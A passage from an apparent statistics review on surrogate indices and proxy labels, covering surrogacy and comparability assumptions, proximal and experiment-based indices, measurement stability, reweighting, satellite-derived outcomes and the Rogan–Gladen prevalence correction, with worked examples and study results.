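Athey and colleagues had the complete data, so they could also check the assumptions. With one quarter of surrogates, long-term employment was still 5.2 points higher among treated people in Riverside than among controls with the same S and X, so surrogacy clearly failed. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points and no longer significant. Comparability still failed with six quarters, as long-term employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among similar people elsewhere, and a significant gap remained even with 24 quarters.

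### Where the extra precision comes from

The index gives a more precise estimate of the treatment effect than the gold outcome does because predictions vary less from person to person, as with the platforms' surrogates described earlier. The gain in precision is larger when S and X explain less of the variation in Y. Suppose half the participants receive a treatment that barely changes S, and the source data are large enough that m is known exactly. If S explains a share R² of the variance of Y, the variance of the estimated effect is R² times what it would be with the gold outcome. A surrogate that explains only 10% of the variance therefore cuts the standard error by 68%, while one that explains 90% cuts it by 5%.

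*Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for trials that do record Y. Assuming surrogacy reduces the estimate's variance more when S and X leave more of the variance of Y unexplained. The weakest surrogates can therefore produce the narrowest intervals, because the analyst has assumed that the treatment does not affect the unexplained part. The very low coverage in Chen's email experiment is a reason for caution, since that estimate also assumed surrogacy.

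Liu and colleagues propose a way to choose among several sets of surrogates. Their procedure estimates the mean squared error of each surrogate-based estimate by comparing it with a reference estimate that does not assume surrogacy, then picks the one with the lowest estimated error. In large samples, the result is essentially no worse than the reference. But the reference requires gold outcomes for at least some participants in the trial, so the procedure cannot be used without them.

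### The bias when an assumption fails

Let π(S, X) be the share of participants with a given S and X who received the treatment, and π(X) the share among all those with that X. Let D(S, X) be the difference in average Y between treated and control participants with the same S and X, which surrogacy requires to be zero. If only surrogacy fails, Athey and colleagues show that

true effect − predicted effect = E_Q[ D(S, X) × π(S, X)(1 − π(S, X)) / (π(X)(1 − π(X))) ]

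Suppose half the participants receive the treatment, and treated people do three points better than controls with the same surrogate value. If the treatment does not change S, the fraction is 1 and the prediction misses all three points. If S partly predicts who was treated, so that π(S, X) is 0.2 for some people and 0.8 for the rest, the fraction is 0.64 and the prediction misses 1.9 points.

The error is smaller in the second case only because comparability requires the source data to contain the same mixture of treated and untreated people as the experiment. If the treatment is new, nobody in the older records can have received it, so when surrogacy fails, comparability generally fails too. If the records match the control arm, the prediction is off by the full average of D among the treated.

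If only comparability fails, the bias is

true effect − predicted effect = E_Q[ (E_Q[Y | S, X] − m(S, X)) × (π(S, X) − π(X)) / (π(X)(1 − π(X))) ]

For any given X, π(S, X) − π(X) averages to zero. An index that is five points too high for everyone therefore still gives the right effect, just as Judge 1's constant error cancelled out of the gaps between systems. This probably helps explain the GAIN result, because GAIN's comparability check measured an average shift in level between Riverside and the other sites.

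An error that varies with S does cause bias. In the training example, the older records show a 30-point difference in later employment between people in and out of work after one year. If that difference is only 20 points in the experiment's population, the true effect is two points, but the surrogate index gives an estimate of three. The more the treatment changes the surrogates, the larger the bias.

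Athey and colleagues also calculate the range of possible effects when one of these assumptions is dropped. If Y can take any value, dropping either surrogacy or comparability leaves every effect possible. For a yes-or-no outcome the range is limited, but still wide. With six quarters of GAIN surrogates, the effect on employment could lie anywhere from −18.6 to 12.4 points without surrogacy, and from −7.6 to 19.4 points without comparability. Both ranges include zero, so in either case the programme could have raised or lowered employment.

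To get narrower bounds, an analyst has to judge how badly an assumption fails. If they are confident that D is always between −c and c, the true effect differs from the predicted effect by at most c times the average fraction in the surrogacy formula. With a predicted effect of three points, c = 2 and a fraction of 0.64, the range is 1.7 to 4.3 points. The value of c does not come from the data, so the analyst has to defend it on other grounds.

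### Why more surrogates do not cure confounding

Adding surrogates helps when the treatment affects the outcome in several ways. An educational programme may raise wages by improving maths, language and social skills, and an index built on maths alone misses the other two. Extra surrogates also help when each is a noisy measure of the same thing, as with a written and an oral exam. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. An index that uses only clicks will overestimate sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website will probably reduce the error.

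Confounding between S and Y is a different problem. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) give an example from streaming services in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscription. An index learned from individual records attributes some of the effect of free time to viewing, so it overstates the benefit of any change that increases viewing. As the earlier example with S = T + U showed, this can happen even when the whole effect of the treatment passes through the surrogate. Adding more measures of viewing helps only to the extent that they reveal how much free time each person has.

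### The proximal surrogate index

In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) try to remove this bias with two extra variables that carry information about the unrecorded confounder U.

- W is available in both datasets. It reflects U but has no other link to the treatment or the surrogates. A test score from before a training programme might reflect ability in this way.
- Z is needed only in the source data. It is related to U, but gives no further information about Y once S, X and U are known. A survey of confidence in job searching might qualify.

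A simple case shows why both are necessary. Let Y = S + U, and let W be U plus random noise. Adding W to the regression removes only part of the confounding, because the noise obscures some of U. Z is related to U but not to the noise in W, so an analyst can use it to estimate the weight W would have without the noise. The corrected index is h = S + W. Randomisation balances W between the arms, so the difference in average h equals the effect on S, which here is also the effect on Y.

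In general, the analyst looks for a function h that satisfies

E_P[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X] = E_P[Y | Z, S, X]

and then uses h in the experiment in place of m.

Hung and Chen tested this on Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. They randomly split the trial into two parts and hid the long-term outcome in one and the treatment in the other, so comparability held by design. The surrogates were earnings and employment in years two and three, and the gold outcomes were the same measures in year four. W was whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate, and Z was whether English was their first language. Standard errors are in brackets.

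| Method | Effect on weekly earnings | Effect on weeks employed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trial result | $15.30 (5.49) | 2.87 (1.14) |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 (3.70) | 0.80 (0.67) |
| Proximal surrogate index | $16.43 (7.92) | 3.50 (1.96) |

The standard index found less than half of the effect on earnings, and adding W and Z to it as ordinary features raised the estimate only to $7.30. Hung and Chen attribute the shortfall to ability. People in training give up work and pay for a while, but the index predicts low later earnings for them, as it would for people whose early earnings are low because of low ability. The same kind of surrogates may have worked so well in Riverside because the programme there urged people to take any available job. Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a shared library of proven indices, and this contrast suggests the library would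 need separate entries for different kinds of job programme.

The proximal estimate is close to the truth, but its standard error is more than twice that of the standard index. Its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32, which also includes the standard estimate, so the test is encouraging but far from decisive. The method also replaces one set of assumptions with another. W must reflect U in the same way in both datasets, Z must be informative enough about U, and the treatment must still affect the outcome only through S. This application also assumes that a person's first language has no direct bearing on later earnings, which is debatable.

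### Learning the index from past experiments

Companies that run many experiments can avoid the confounding in another way. Bibaut and colleagues look for a function h whose average matches the average of Y in every arm of every past experiment:

E[h(S) | arm a] = E[Y | arm a]

Randomisation gives each arm the same average amount of free time. If treatments affect Y only through S, differences in Y between arms must come from differences in S, so h captures the surrogates' causal effect on Y and not just their ability to predict it.

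This requires many past experiments, since each arm contributes only one equation. The new treatment must also change the surrogates in ways that some combination of past treatments did. Bibaut and colleagues further assume that the effect of S on Y adds to the effect of U, so that, for example, an extra hour of viewing changes retention by the same amount for busy people as for idle ones. Their extension handles treatments that partly bypass S, but it needs other short-term measures that capture the part of the effect that bypasses S.

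Small experiments add the bias already seen with small treatment centres, because chance differences between the arms move S and Y together. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe illustrate this with placebo experiments. Analysts shuffle users between arms so that no treatment effect exists, yet the apparent effects on short-term and long-term metrics are strongly related. Bibaut and colleagues deal with this bias by splitting each arm in two and multiplying the error in one half by the error in the other, so that independent noise averages out.

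Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, model treatment effects instead of individual outcomes. Their method finds the past experiments whose early effects most resemble those of the new one, and fits a regression of long-term effects on early effects in that group. They developed it with data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, using the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55. The data showed violations of both surrogacy and comparability, but treatment effects were generally more stable over time than outcomes. The method does not need surrogacy, but it assumes that the new experiment comes from the same population as the past ones, and it reduces each experiment, however large, to a single observation.

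Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that the standard index estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that stops when the experiment ends, such as a training course. A permanent product change, such as a new recommendation algorithm, keeps affecting users after the experiment ends. The paper's method learns to predict each period's surrogates from the previous period's surrogates and treatment, then applies that step repeatedly to project the effect forward. In two experiments on the Chinese platform WeChat, each with over a million users, it reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simple forecasting methods.

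### What companies report

Most of the specialists at the workshop expect an index learned from ordinary user records to be biased, and some from media platforms doubt that anyone could ever remove the confounding between early and later engagement. They cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which estimates from non-experimental data were often biased despite rich controls, and some had the wrong sign.

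Platforms relying on short-run engagement have also misjudged the direction of an effect. Facebook removed the quality terms from some users' feed ranking, including the terms that limited clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent people only the more relevant notifications, the time they spent on the site fell at first, but a year later it was higher than the comparison group's. Microsoft deliberately showed some Bing users worse search results. These users refined their searches more, which can look like engagement, and then gradually came back less often.

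Such reversals are the exception, though, and the participants often found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the long-run metric. In GAIN, this approach gave an estimate nearly twice the true effect, but the sign was right, and the participants mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the true effect. They agreed that the simple surrogate does badly for rare events such as travel bookings, for new products, and for changes that raise revenue now but lower engagement. Managers also want to know why a surrogate moved, which is hard to work out when it is an index built from many variables by a complex model.

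The participants prefer to learn an index from experiments where possible. Few companies have enough long experiments, because an index with ten components needs at least ten relevant ones. An index learned from notification experiments may be badly wrong for a change in ranking, and can go out of date even for notifications. A few long experiments are still enough to check an existing index, and the participants saw no substitute for this check.

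Despite the expected bias, two organisations reported that an index learned from user records usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, found something similar when choosing which digital subscribers of the *Boston Globe* to offer a discount. They predicted each subscriber's long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading, and used the predictions to decide whom to target. The resulting policy performed about as well as one based on actual long-term revenue, with no statistically significant difference. Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little statistical power, although Yang and colleagues could rule out large losses. Targeting also tolerates more error than estimating an effect, because an error in a subscriber's predicted gain matters only if it changes which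 offer looks best.

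## Which relation between proxy and gold labels stays stable when the population changes

The economists Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement with Validation Samples*, recommend collecting gold labels for a random sample of the cases under study. An analyst can then measure the proxy's errors directly and needs to assume very little about the proxy. Often this is impossible, and the only gold labels come from another region, an earlier year or a different group of patients. The analyst then has to assume that some relation between the proxy S and the gold label Y is the same in the source and target populations. A companion lecture, Dell and Rambachan's *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (2026), compares two candidates:

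- Comparability, the assumption behind the surrogate index: Q(Y | S, X) = P(Y | S, X). Dell and Rambachan call it outcome stability.
- Measurement stability: Q(S | Y, X) = P(S | Y, X). Cases with the same gold label and features have the same chance of each proxy value in both populations. For yes-or-no labels, this means that the TPR and FPR do not change.

Comparability is covariate shift with the proxy counted among the features. Measurement stability is what label shift implies for the proxy.

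### The estimator each assumption implies

Let θ be the prevalence, the share of cases in the target population whose gold label is yes. We leave out X to keep the formulas short.

Under comparability, θ is the average surrogate index over the target cases. For a yes-or-no proxy, this is

θ = P(Y = 1 | S = 1) × Q(S = 1) + P(Y = 1 | S = 0) × Q(S = 0)

As before, every proxy value in the target must also occur in the source.

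Under measurement stability, the analyst starts from the share of positive proxies in the target, which is a mixture of true and false positives:

Q(S = 1) = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = [Q(S = 1) − FPR] / (TPR − FPR)

The source must contain cases with each gold label, and TPR must differ from FPR.

In an invented example, prevalence in the source population is 50%, and the proxy has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. The gold label is therefore yes for 80% of cases with a positive proxy and for 20% of the rest. In the target population, 26% of cases have a positive proxy. The target prevalence is 0.8 × 26% + 0.2 × 74% = 35.6% if comparability holds, but (26 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 10% if measurement stability holds.

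| Per 1,000 target cases | Comparability holds | Measurement stability holds |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy yes, gold yes | 208 | 80 |
| Proxy yes, gold no | 52 | 180 |
| Proxy no, gold yes | 148 | 20 |
| Proxy no, gold no | 592 | 720 |
| Prevalence | 35.6% | 10% |
| TPR in the target | 58% | 80% |
| FPR in the target | 8% | 20% |
| Gold yes among positive proxies | 80% | 31% |

Both columns contain 260 positive and 740 negative proxy labels, so an analyst who has only the proxy labels cannot tell which column is true, even with more target data.

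The two estimates also differ in precision. With 1,000 target cases, the share of positive proxies has a standard error of 1.4 points. The comparability formula multiplies this error by 0.6, giving 0.8 points, while the other formula divides it by 0.6, giving 2.3 points. The narrower interval is not a reason to prefer the comparability assumption.

### Why both assumptions rarely hold together

Suppose comparability holds. Bayes' rule then gives the proxy's behaviour in the target:

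Q(S = s | Y = y) = P(S = s | Y = y) × [Q(S = s) / P(S = s)] ÷ [Q(Y = y) / P(Y = y)]

For measurement stability to hold as well, the two ratios in square brackets must be equal for every pair of s and y that can occur together. If some proxy value occurs with both gold labels, then Q(Y = 1)/P(Y = 1) and Q(Y = 0)/P(Y = 0) must both equal the ratio for that proxy value, and therefore each other. Since the shares of yes and no add up to one in each population, both ratios must then be 1, so the two populations have the same prevalence. If no proxy value occurs with both gold labels, the proxy predicts the gold label perfectly.

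Dell and Rambachan regard both cases as unrealistic. Source data from another place or time will usually have a different prevalence, and real proxies make mistakes. They note that the same conflict arises in algorithmic fairness. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect risk score cannot both indicate the same chance of reoffending in each group and have the same error rates in each group.

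Both assumptions can hold if prevalence is the same in the two populations at each value of the recorded features X, because the argument above applies separately to cases with the same X. Suppose a disease is more common in the target population only because its people are older, and the test has the same error rates in both populations at any given age. Both formulas then give the same answer once the analyst adjusts for age. Recording whatever explains the difference in prevalence is therefore the best way to avoid choosing between the assumptions, but it is hard to know whether X explains all of it.

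### What a wrong choice costs

The error from choosing wrongly depends on how good the proxy is. Dell and Rambachan measure this by κ, the share of the variance of Y that the proxy accounts for in the source. For yes-or-no labels κ is the squared correlation, which is 0.6² = 0.36 in the example. If measurement stability holds but the analyst assumes comparability, the estimate will be

source prevalence + κ × (target prevalence − source prevalence)

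With a true target prevalence of 10%, the estimate is 50 + 0.36 × (10 − 50) = 35.6%, which captures only 36% of the real change. An analyst who makes the opposite mistake exaggerates the change by a factor of 1/κ, or nearly threefold, and estimates 10% when the true prevalence is 35.6%. Even a proxy with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% has a κ of only 0.81 in this source population, so wrongly assuming comparability would miss about a fifth of the change.

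Simulations by Haya Alsharif and colleagues, which the lecture summarises, also suggest that accurate proxy labels do little to prevent bias when the population changes. They used forest data from the Democratic Republic of Congo, Brazil and Indonesia, with a target area more heavily forested than the source. The satellite predictions were excellent, with an AUC (the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one) of at least 0.979. The simulations were designed so that measurement stability held. Estimates that relied on it were nearly unbiased, while the alternatives were severely biased.

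A treatment can cause the same error within a single experiment by changing the prevalence in one arm. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) reviewed papers from leading economics journals that used satellite images or similar data as outcomes. Half of those papers in effect treated the data as surrogates and compared the average surrogate index in the two arms.

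Suppose payments to farmers cut the share of fields they burn from 50% to 30%, and a satellite classifier flags 80% of burned fields and 20% of unburned ones. It will flag 50% of control fields and 38% of treated fields. An analyst who estimates how often flagged and unflagged fields burn from data where half the fields burned will predict burning rates of 50% in the control arm and 42.8% in the treated arm, a reduction of 7.2 points instead of 20. The estimate is again κ times the true effect. Statistical surrogacy fails because an unflagged field has a 20% chance of having burned in the control arm but only about a 10% chance in the treated arm, even though the classifier's error rates are the same in both.

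Rambachan and colleagues instead combine the treatment's effect on the signal, measured in the experiment, with the outcome's effect on the signal, measured in the source data. In the example, dividing the 12-point fall in flags by 0.6 gives the correct 20 points. Their full method handles raw images and does not require a correct model of how images relate to outcomes. It also lets the analyst check whether the signal carries enough information about the outcome and whether different numerical summaries of the images give the same effect estimate. If the source contains no treated fields, the analyst must also assume that the payments do not change how a burned or unburned field looks.

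They applied the method to an experiment in India that paid farmers not to burn crop residue, and concluded that the usual approach understated the benefit by 47%. The experiment had no reliable ground measurements to check this estimate against, because inspectors could not time their visits to the short period between harvest and tilling. A trial of an anti-poverty programme in India provided a better test because it had survey outcomes for comparison. The new method's estimate came close to the effect measured in the surveys.

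### Using causal direction to choose

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers mostly list threats to generalisation and seldom state the conditions that would justify it, preferring to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their theory of transportability addresses whether an analyst may apply a causal effect found in an experiment to a population where experiments are impossible. The analyst draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and marks each variable whose causes may differ between the populations. Formal rules then determine, before anyone looks at data, whether the transfer is possible and what to measure in each population.

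The same kind of diagram helps to choose between comparability and measurement stability. Let M stand for whatever differs between the populations.

- M → Y → S. The outcome produces the proxy, and the populations differ in what causes the outcome. Once we know Y, M carries no further information about S, so measurement stability holds.
- M → S → Y. The proxy comes before the outcome and affects it, and the populations differ in what causes the proxy. Once we know S, M carries no further information about Y, so comparability holds.
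- M → S → Y, with an unrecorded U that affects both S and Y. Among cases with the same S, those from a population where S tends to be high for other reasons will have a different average U. Comparability fails even though S affects Y in exactly the same way in both populations.

The diagram with U shows the usual worry about surrogate endpoints, which is that something affects both the surrogate and the outcome. In the earlier example with S = T + U and Y = S + U, suppose nobody in the source population takes the drug and everybody in the target does. Then Y equals 2S in the source and 2S − 1 in the target. The confounding that breaks statistical surrogacy within a trial also breaks comparability between populations whenever they differ in what drives the surrogate.

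Dell and Rambachan base their practical advice on the causal direction between the proxy and the gold label. When the gold label causes the proxy, they suggest starting from measurement stability. For example, burning a field changes how it reflects light, and the physics is the same in the next district. The main threats are technical, such as a new sensor, a different season or a change in how software processes the images. When the proxy merely predicts the gold label, as mobile phone use predicts a household's consumption or a short-term outcome predicts a long-term one, they suggest starting from comparability. The threats are then changes in behaviour, institutions or treatment. This advice seems sensible as a default, but it is weaker for predictive proxies, since a correlation without a physical mechanism has less reason to persist.

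A judge's verdicts fit neither pattern, because the judge and the experts both react to the text of an answer and neither verdict causes the other. Suppose experts accept half of the plain answers and half of the polished ones. The judge has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% for plain answers, and 95% and 60% for polished ones. If the share of polished answers rises from 20% to 80%, the overall TPR rises from 83% to 92% and the FPR from 28% to 52%. Among answers the judge accepts, the share that experts also accept falls from 75% to 64%. Both assumptions therefore fail even though the prevalence has not changed. They hold again if the analyst treats plain and polished answers separately, but the analyst must first know that polish affects the judge's error rates.

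The target data can sometimes contradict measurement stability. If only 15% of target cases had a positive proxy in the worked example, the formula would give a prevalence of −8%, which is impossible, so either the error rates have changed or the sample is too small. A proxy with more than two values allows a stricter check. If 20% of cases receive a middle score regardless of their gold label, about 20% of cases in every target population should receive it too. Comparability cannot be checked this way without gold labels from the target.

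### Reweighting by density ratios

When comparability or covariate shift is plausible, an analyst can make source cases represent the target by weighting them. The weight is the density ratio

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

which is how common a type of case is in the target relative to the source. If Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X), then for any quantity f that depends on X and Y,

E_Q[f(X, Y)] = E_P[w(X) × f(X, Y)]

Suppose a proxy agrees with the gold label for 95% of young patients and 70% of old ones. In a source population that is 80% young, overall agreement is 90%. To estimate agreement in a target population that is 40% young, analysts can weight young source patients by 0.5 and old ones by 3, which gives 80%. With many features, they usually train a classifier to distinguish source cases from target cases and convert its probabilities into weights.

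The method needs overlap, meaning that every type of case in the target must also occur reasonably often in the source. In the example, 1,000 gold labels carry about as much information after weighting as 500 unweighted ones, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw². If only 2% of the source patients were old and 60% of the target patients were, each old patient would get a weight of 30, and the 1,000 labels would carry about as much information as 55 unweighted ones. If the source had no old patients, weighting could not make up for their absence. An analyst could still extrapolate from young patients, but the result would depend entirely on the extrapolation. For this reason, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) assumes that the density ratio never exceeds a fixed limit.

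Modern versions combine the weights with a regression that predicts Y from X. They average the predictions over the target, then add the weighted average of the regression's errors in the source. The remaining bias depends on the product of the error in the weights and the error in the regression, so it is zero if either is exactly right and small if both are nearly right.

Weighting cannot correct for a change in the relation between X and Y. In simulations by Ulichney and Coston, every method they tried, including their own, became more biased as Q(Y | X) moved further from P(Y | X). Weighting on the proxy also assumes comparability. In the worked example, positive cases would get a weight of 0.52 and negative cases 1.48, giving a weighted prevalence of 35.6% in the source. If measurement stability held instead, this estimate would be more than three times too high.

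Source labels can also come from a selective sample of the source population. Ulichney and Coston studied intensive-care records in which a laboratory result exists only if a doctor ordered the test. They trained models at one hospital and estimated the models' error at three others, using weights to adjust for both the differences between hospitals and the chance that a doctor orders the test. For a blood marker of heart strain, the error at the original hospital was well below the estimates for two of the others. The true error for untested patients is unknown, so this gap does not prove that the adjusted estimates are right. In simulations based on the same records, where the truth was known, methods that corrected only one of the two problems were often biased.

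### Gold and proxy labels in separate samples

Sometimes no source contains both kinds of label for the same cases. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, consider three samples: a small one with gold labels, a larger one with proxy labels, and a target sample with only the features X. The goal is to learn how well a model trained on the proxy labels will predict the gold label in the target.

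Let m_S(x) be the chance of a positive proxy for a case with features x, and m_Y(x) the chance of a positive gold label. The model classifies a case as positive when m_S(x) is at least some threshold c. Its TPR in the target is

TPR = E_Q[m_Y(X) × 1{m_S(X) ≥ c}] / E_Q[m_Y(X)]

where 1{...} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The proxy sample provides m_S, the gold sample provides m_Y, and the target provides the mix of cases. The key assumption is that m_Y is the same in the gold sample and the target. The proxy labels may be badly biased, since the purpose is to find out how much damage they do.

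Inserting estimates of m_S and m_Y directly into the formula gives intervals that are far too narrow. Shi and colleagues add two corrections, each with its own density ratio. The first uses the gold sample to remove errors in m_Y. The second uses the proxy sample to deal with errors in m_S. It uses mainly cases close to the threshold c, because errors in m_S matter only there, where a small error can move a case to the other side. In one set of simulations, nominal 95% intervals covered the truth 10% to 30% of the time without the corrections and 93% to 96% of the time with them.

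Shi and colleagues tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The gold sample was 2,816 early contests with human votes. A panel of six language models supplied proxy labels for 3,590 later contests, and the target was 1,499 contests that came later still. In the second application, the gold label was whether a Californian earned more than $50,000, and the proxy label came from Gemini 3.5 Flash's guess at the person's income. There were 447 gold labels, 552 proxy labels and 186,193 target cases. In both studies, they revealed the target's gold labels only after completing the analysis.

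| AUC in the target | Chatbot Arena | Income |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.797 | 0.707 |
| Gold-sample correction only | 0.825 | 0.838 |
| Both corrections | 0.848 | 0.866 |
| 95% interval with both | 0.814 to 0.881 | 0.822 to 0.911 |
| Revealed gold labels | 0.810 | 0.855 |

The corrections clearly succeeded in the income study, where they removed most of a large error. In Chatbot Arena, they moved the estimate away from the revealed figure, which lies just below the corrected interval. Shi and colleagues take this result as support for their broader conclusion that the model still predicts human votes well in the later period. They add that the estimate and the revealed figure need not match, because the estimate describes an ideal model trained on unlimited proxy labels, while the revealed figure describes the models they fitted.

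The difference may also come from how the shifts arose. In the income study, the researchers created the shift by sampling people according to age, so the relation between features and income could not change. In Chatbot Arena, users and their tastes may have changed over time, and no density ratio corrects for that. The income study therefore mainly tests the statistics, while Chatbot Arena also tests the assumption that m_Y is stable.

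### Whether satellite predictions transfer

The best evidence on how proxies behave in new places comes from satellite images. In *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?*, Proctor, Carleton and colleagues (2025) used one set of images to predict 115 outcomes, from female literacy to bird diversity. On average, the images explained about half the variation in ground measurements, and social outcomes were generally as easy to predict as natural ones.

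Predictions were much less accurate far from the training data. Dell and Rambachan report that the median R² fell from 0.44 when Proctor and colleagues tested on randomly chosen locations to 0.22 when they separated the training and test areas geographically. In similar tests by Dell and Rambachan, a predictor of living standards trained on 1,064 Kenyan survey clusters lost only a little accuracy elsewhere in Kenya. In Ethiopia it lost roughly 80% of its advantage over guessing the average, and in the worst case it did worse than that guess. A predictor of forest cover in Uganda became less accurate over time, and more so when the region changed too.

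R² can fall even when comparability holds, because the same relation explains a smaller share of the variation if living standards vary less in the target. Doing worse than predicting the target average for every image is stronger evidence against comparability, because a predictor that gives the correct average outcome given each image cannot do worse than that. Either the relation between images and living standards was different in Ethiopia, or the Ethiopian images were unlike anything in the Kenyan data, so overlap failed.

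These tests don't directly show whether measurement is stable, meaning whether places with the same living standards look the same from above in different regions. Dell and Rambachan note that an accurate predictor can give a biased estimate of an effect, and that a fairly inaccurate one can still give an unbiased estimate. Researchers would therefore need to compare error rates and calibration across regions, as well as accuracy. Stability probably differs between outcomes, because roofs and roads are visible in an image, while access to a bank account, another part of the Kenyan index, is only correlated with what the image shows.

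### Worst-case methods

An analyst who believes that one of the two assumptions holds, but does not know which, can report both answers. If neither is credible, the true value may lie outside the range between them. Dell and Rambachan suggest limiting how far the assumed stable relation can change, as in the earlier bounds for the surrogate index. In the worked example, if the chance of a positive gold label at each proxy value may differ from the source by up to ten percentage points, prevalence lies between 25.6% and 45.6%. Prevalence is sure to exceed 30% if the differences are less than 5.6 points. The ten-point limit rules out the 10% answer, which requires the share of positive proxies that are correct to fall by 49 points.

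Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, also optimise for a worst case, but over the possible relations between a patient's results with treatment and the same patient's results without it, which no trial can reveal. They assume that treated and untreated outcomes have the same distribution given X in the source trial and the target, and that the density ratio is bounded. The method therefore does not help when the relation between proxy and gold labels changes between populations.

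For example, suppose that in each arm of a trial, a quarter of patients have each combination of good or bad marker and good or bad outcome. The treatment might improve both the marker and the outcome in some patients and worsen both in others, affecting half of the patients in total and changing nothing in the rest. Or, in that half, it might improve one and worsen the other. Both possibilities fit the trial data exactly, but the marker's change is a good guide to whether the patient benefited in the first case and suggests the opposite of what happened in the second.

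Let Δ_Y be the treatment's effect on a patient's outcome and Δ_S its effect on the surrogate. Liu, Jiang and colleagues approximate Δ_Y by β × Δ_S and define the usefulness of the surrogate as the resulting reduction in squared error:

E[Δ_Y²] − E[(Δ_Y − βΔ_S)²] = 2β E[Δ_S Δ_Y] − β² E[Δ_S²]

They consider nearly every correlation between treated and untreated results that is consistent with the trial, and choose the β with the highest worst-case usefulness. Setting β to zero ignores the surrogate and gives a usefulness of zero, so the chosen β never has a worst-case usefulness below zero. If the worst-case usefulness is positive, the effects on the transformed surrogate βS and on the outcome are positively aligned on average, whichever of these correlations is true. The surrogate paradox is still possible, because it concerns average effects. A worst-case usefulness of zero means only that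 the data cannot guarantee the surrogate is useful, and the surrogate may still be good.

This protection makes the method cautious, so it often shrinks β towards zero and predicts little or no effect where a less careful method would have been right. Liu, Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with kidney trials, using the change in filtration rate (a measure of kidney function) after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years. The target was a trial of 255 patients on different diets, where the actual two-year effect was 1.7 with a standard error of 0.7. The table shows predictions of that effect, with standard errors in brackets. The alternative method assumes that a patient's treated and untreated results are independent.

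| Source trial | Patients | Worst-case usefulness (0 to 1) | Worst-case prediction | Prediction assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD-A | 584 | 0.28 | 2.3 (2.7) | 2.3 (9.2) |
| DAPA-CKD | 4,041 | 0.60 | 1.2 (0.7) | 1.5 (1.5) |
| ALTITUDE | 8,150 | 0.00 | 0.0 (2.2) | 3.9 (8.4) |

The worst-case predictions have smaller standard errors, but because of the largest source trial, the method discarded a surrogate measured only six months before the outcome. The published figures also imply that the 18-month effect in the target trial was about 1.67, and assuming that this effect would last until two years would have given an almost exact prediction. The match is partly due to chance, and both figures come from the same patients, but neither of the more elaborate methods improved on this simplest prediction here.

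## What can be concluded when labelling bias is only partly known

An analyst rarely knows a proxy's TPR and FPR exactly but often knows something about them, for instance that a test catches between 80% and 90% of cases. Partial knowledge can support firm conclusions, though how firm depends partly on whether the proxy has the same error rates everywhere.

### What the errors depend on

In the simplest case, the chance of an error depends only on the gold label. Suppose police arrest one in five people who commit an offence, wherever they live, and never arrest anyone innocent. Arrests then understate offending by a factor of five, but a district with twice as many offenders also has twice as many arrests, so relative comparisons between districts are correct.

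If police arrest two in five offenders in a heavily patrolled district but one in five in another with the same amount of crime, the first district will have twice as many arrests. The TPR then depends on where a person lives, so a single correction for all districts would leave the comparison between them wrong. Counting everyone without an arrest as innocent gives offenders who escape arrest a wrong label, whereas untested patients in the hospital records that Ulichney and Coston studied have no label.

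Health spending is a well-documented example of a proxy label whose errors depend on group. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm predicts health care costs as a proxy for illness. Black patients have less access to care, so the same illness leads to less spending. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Predicting costs more accurately would not remove it, because the bias is in the label.

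A judge's errors can depend on the system it grades. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the most accurate model from each of several developers as a judge and graded other models' multiple-choice answers against the judge's answers. Each judge tended to score stronger models too low. It tended to score weaker models too high, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. The inflation was largest for models from the judge's own developer.

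### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the error rates depend only on the gold label and the analyst knows them, the formula for measurement stability recovers the prevalence θ. It is the one that gave 10% in the earlier example where comparability gave 35.6%. With q for the proxy rate, the share of cases with a positive proxy label, it reads

θ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the uncorrected share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence.

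According to a software guide from the Bristol Vaccine Centre, the exact error rates the software requires are very hard to obtain. Small mistakes in these rates affect the prevalence estimate more as the TPR approaches the FPR, because the formula divides by their difference. In the table below, the true prevalence is always 10% and the analyst has 1,000 proxy labels.

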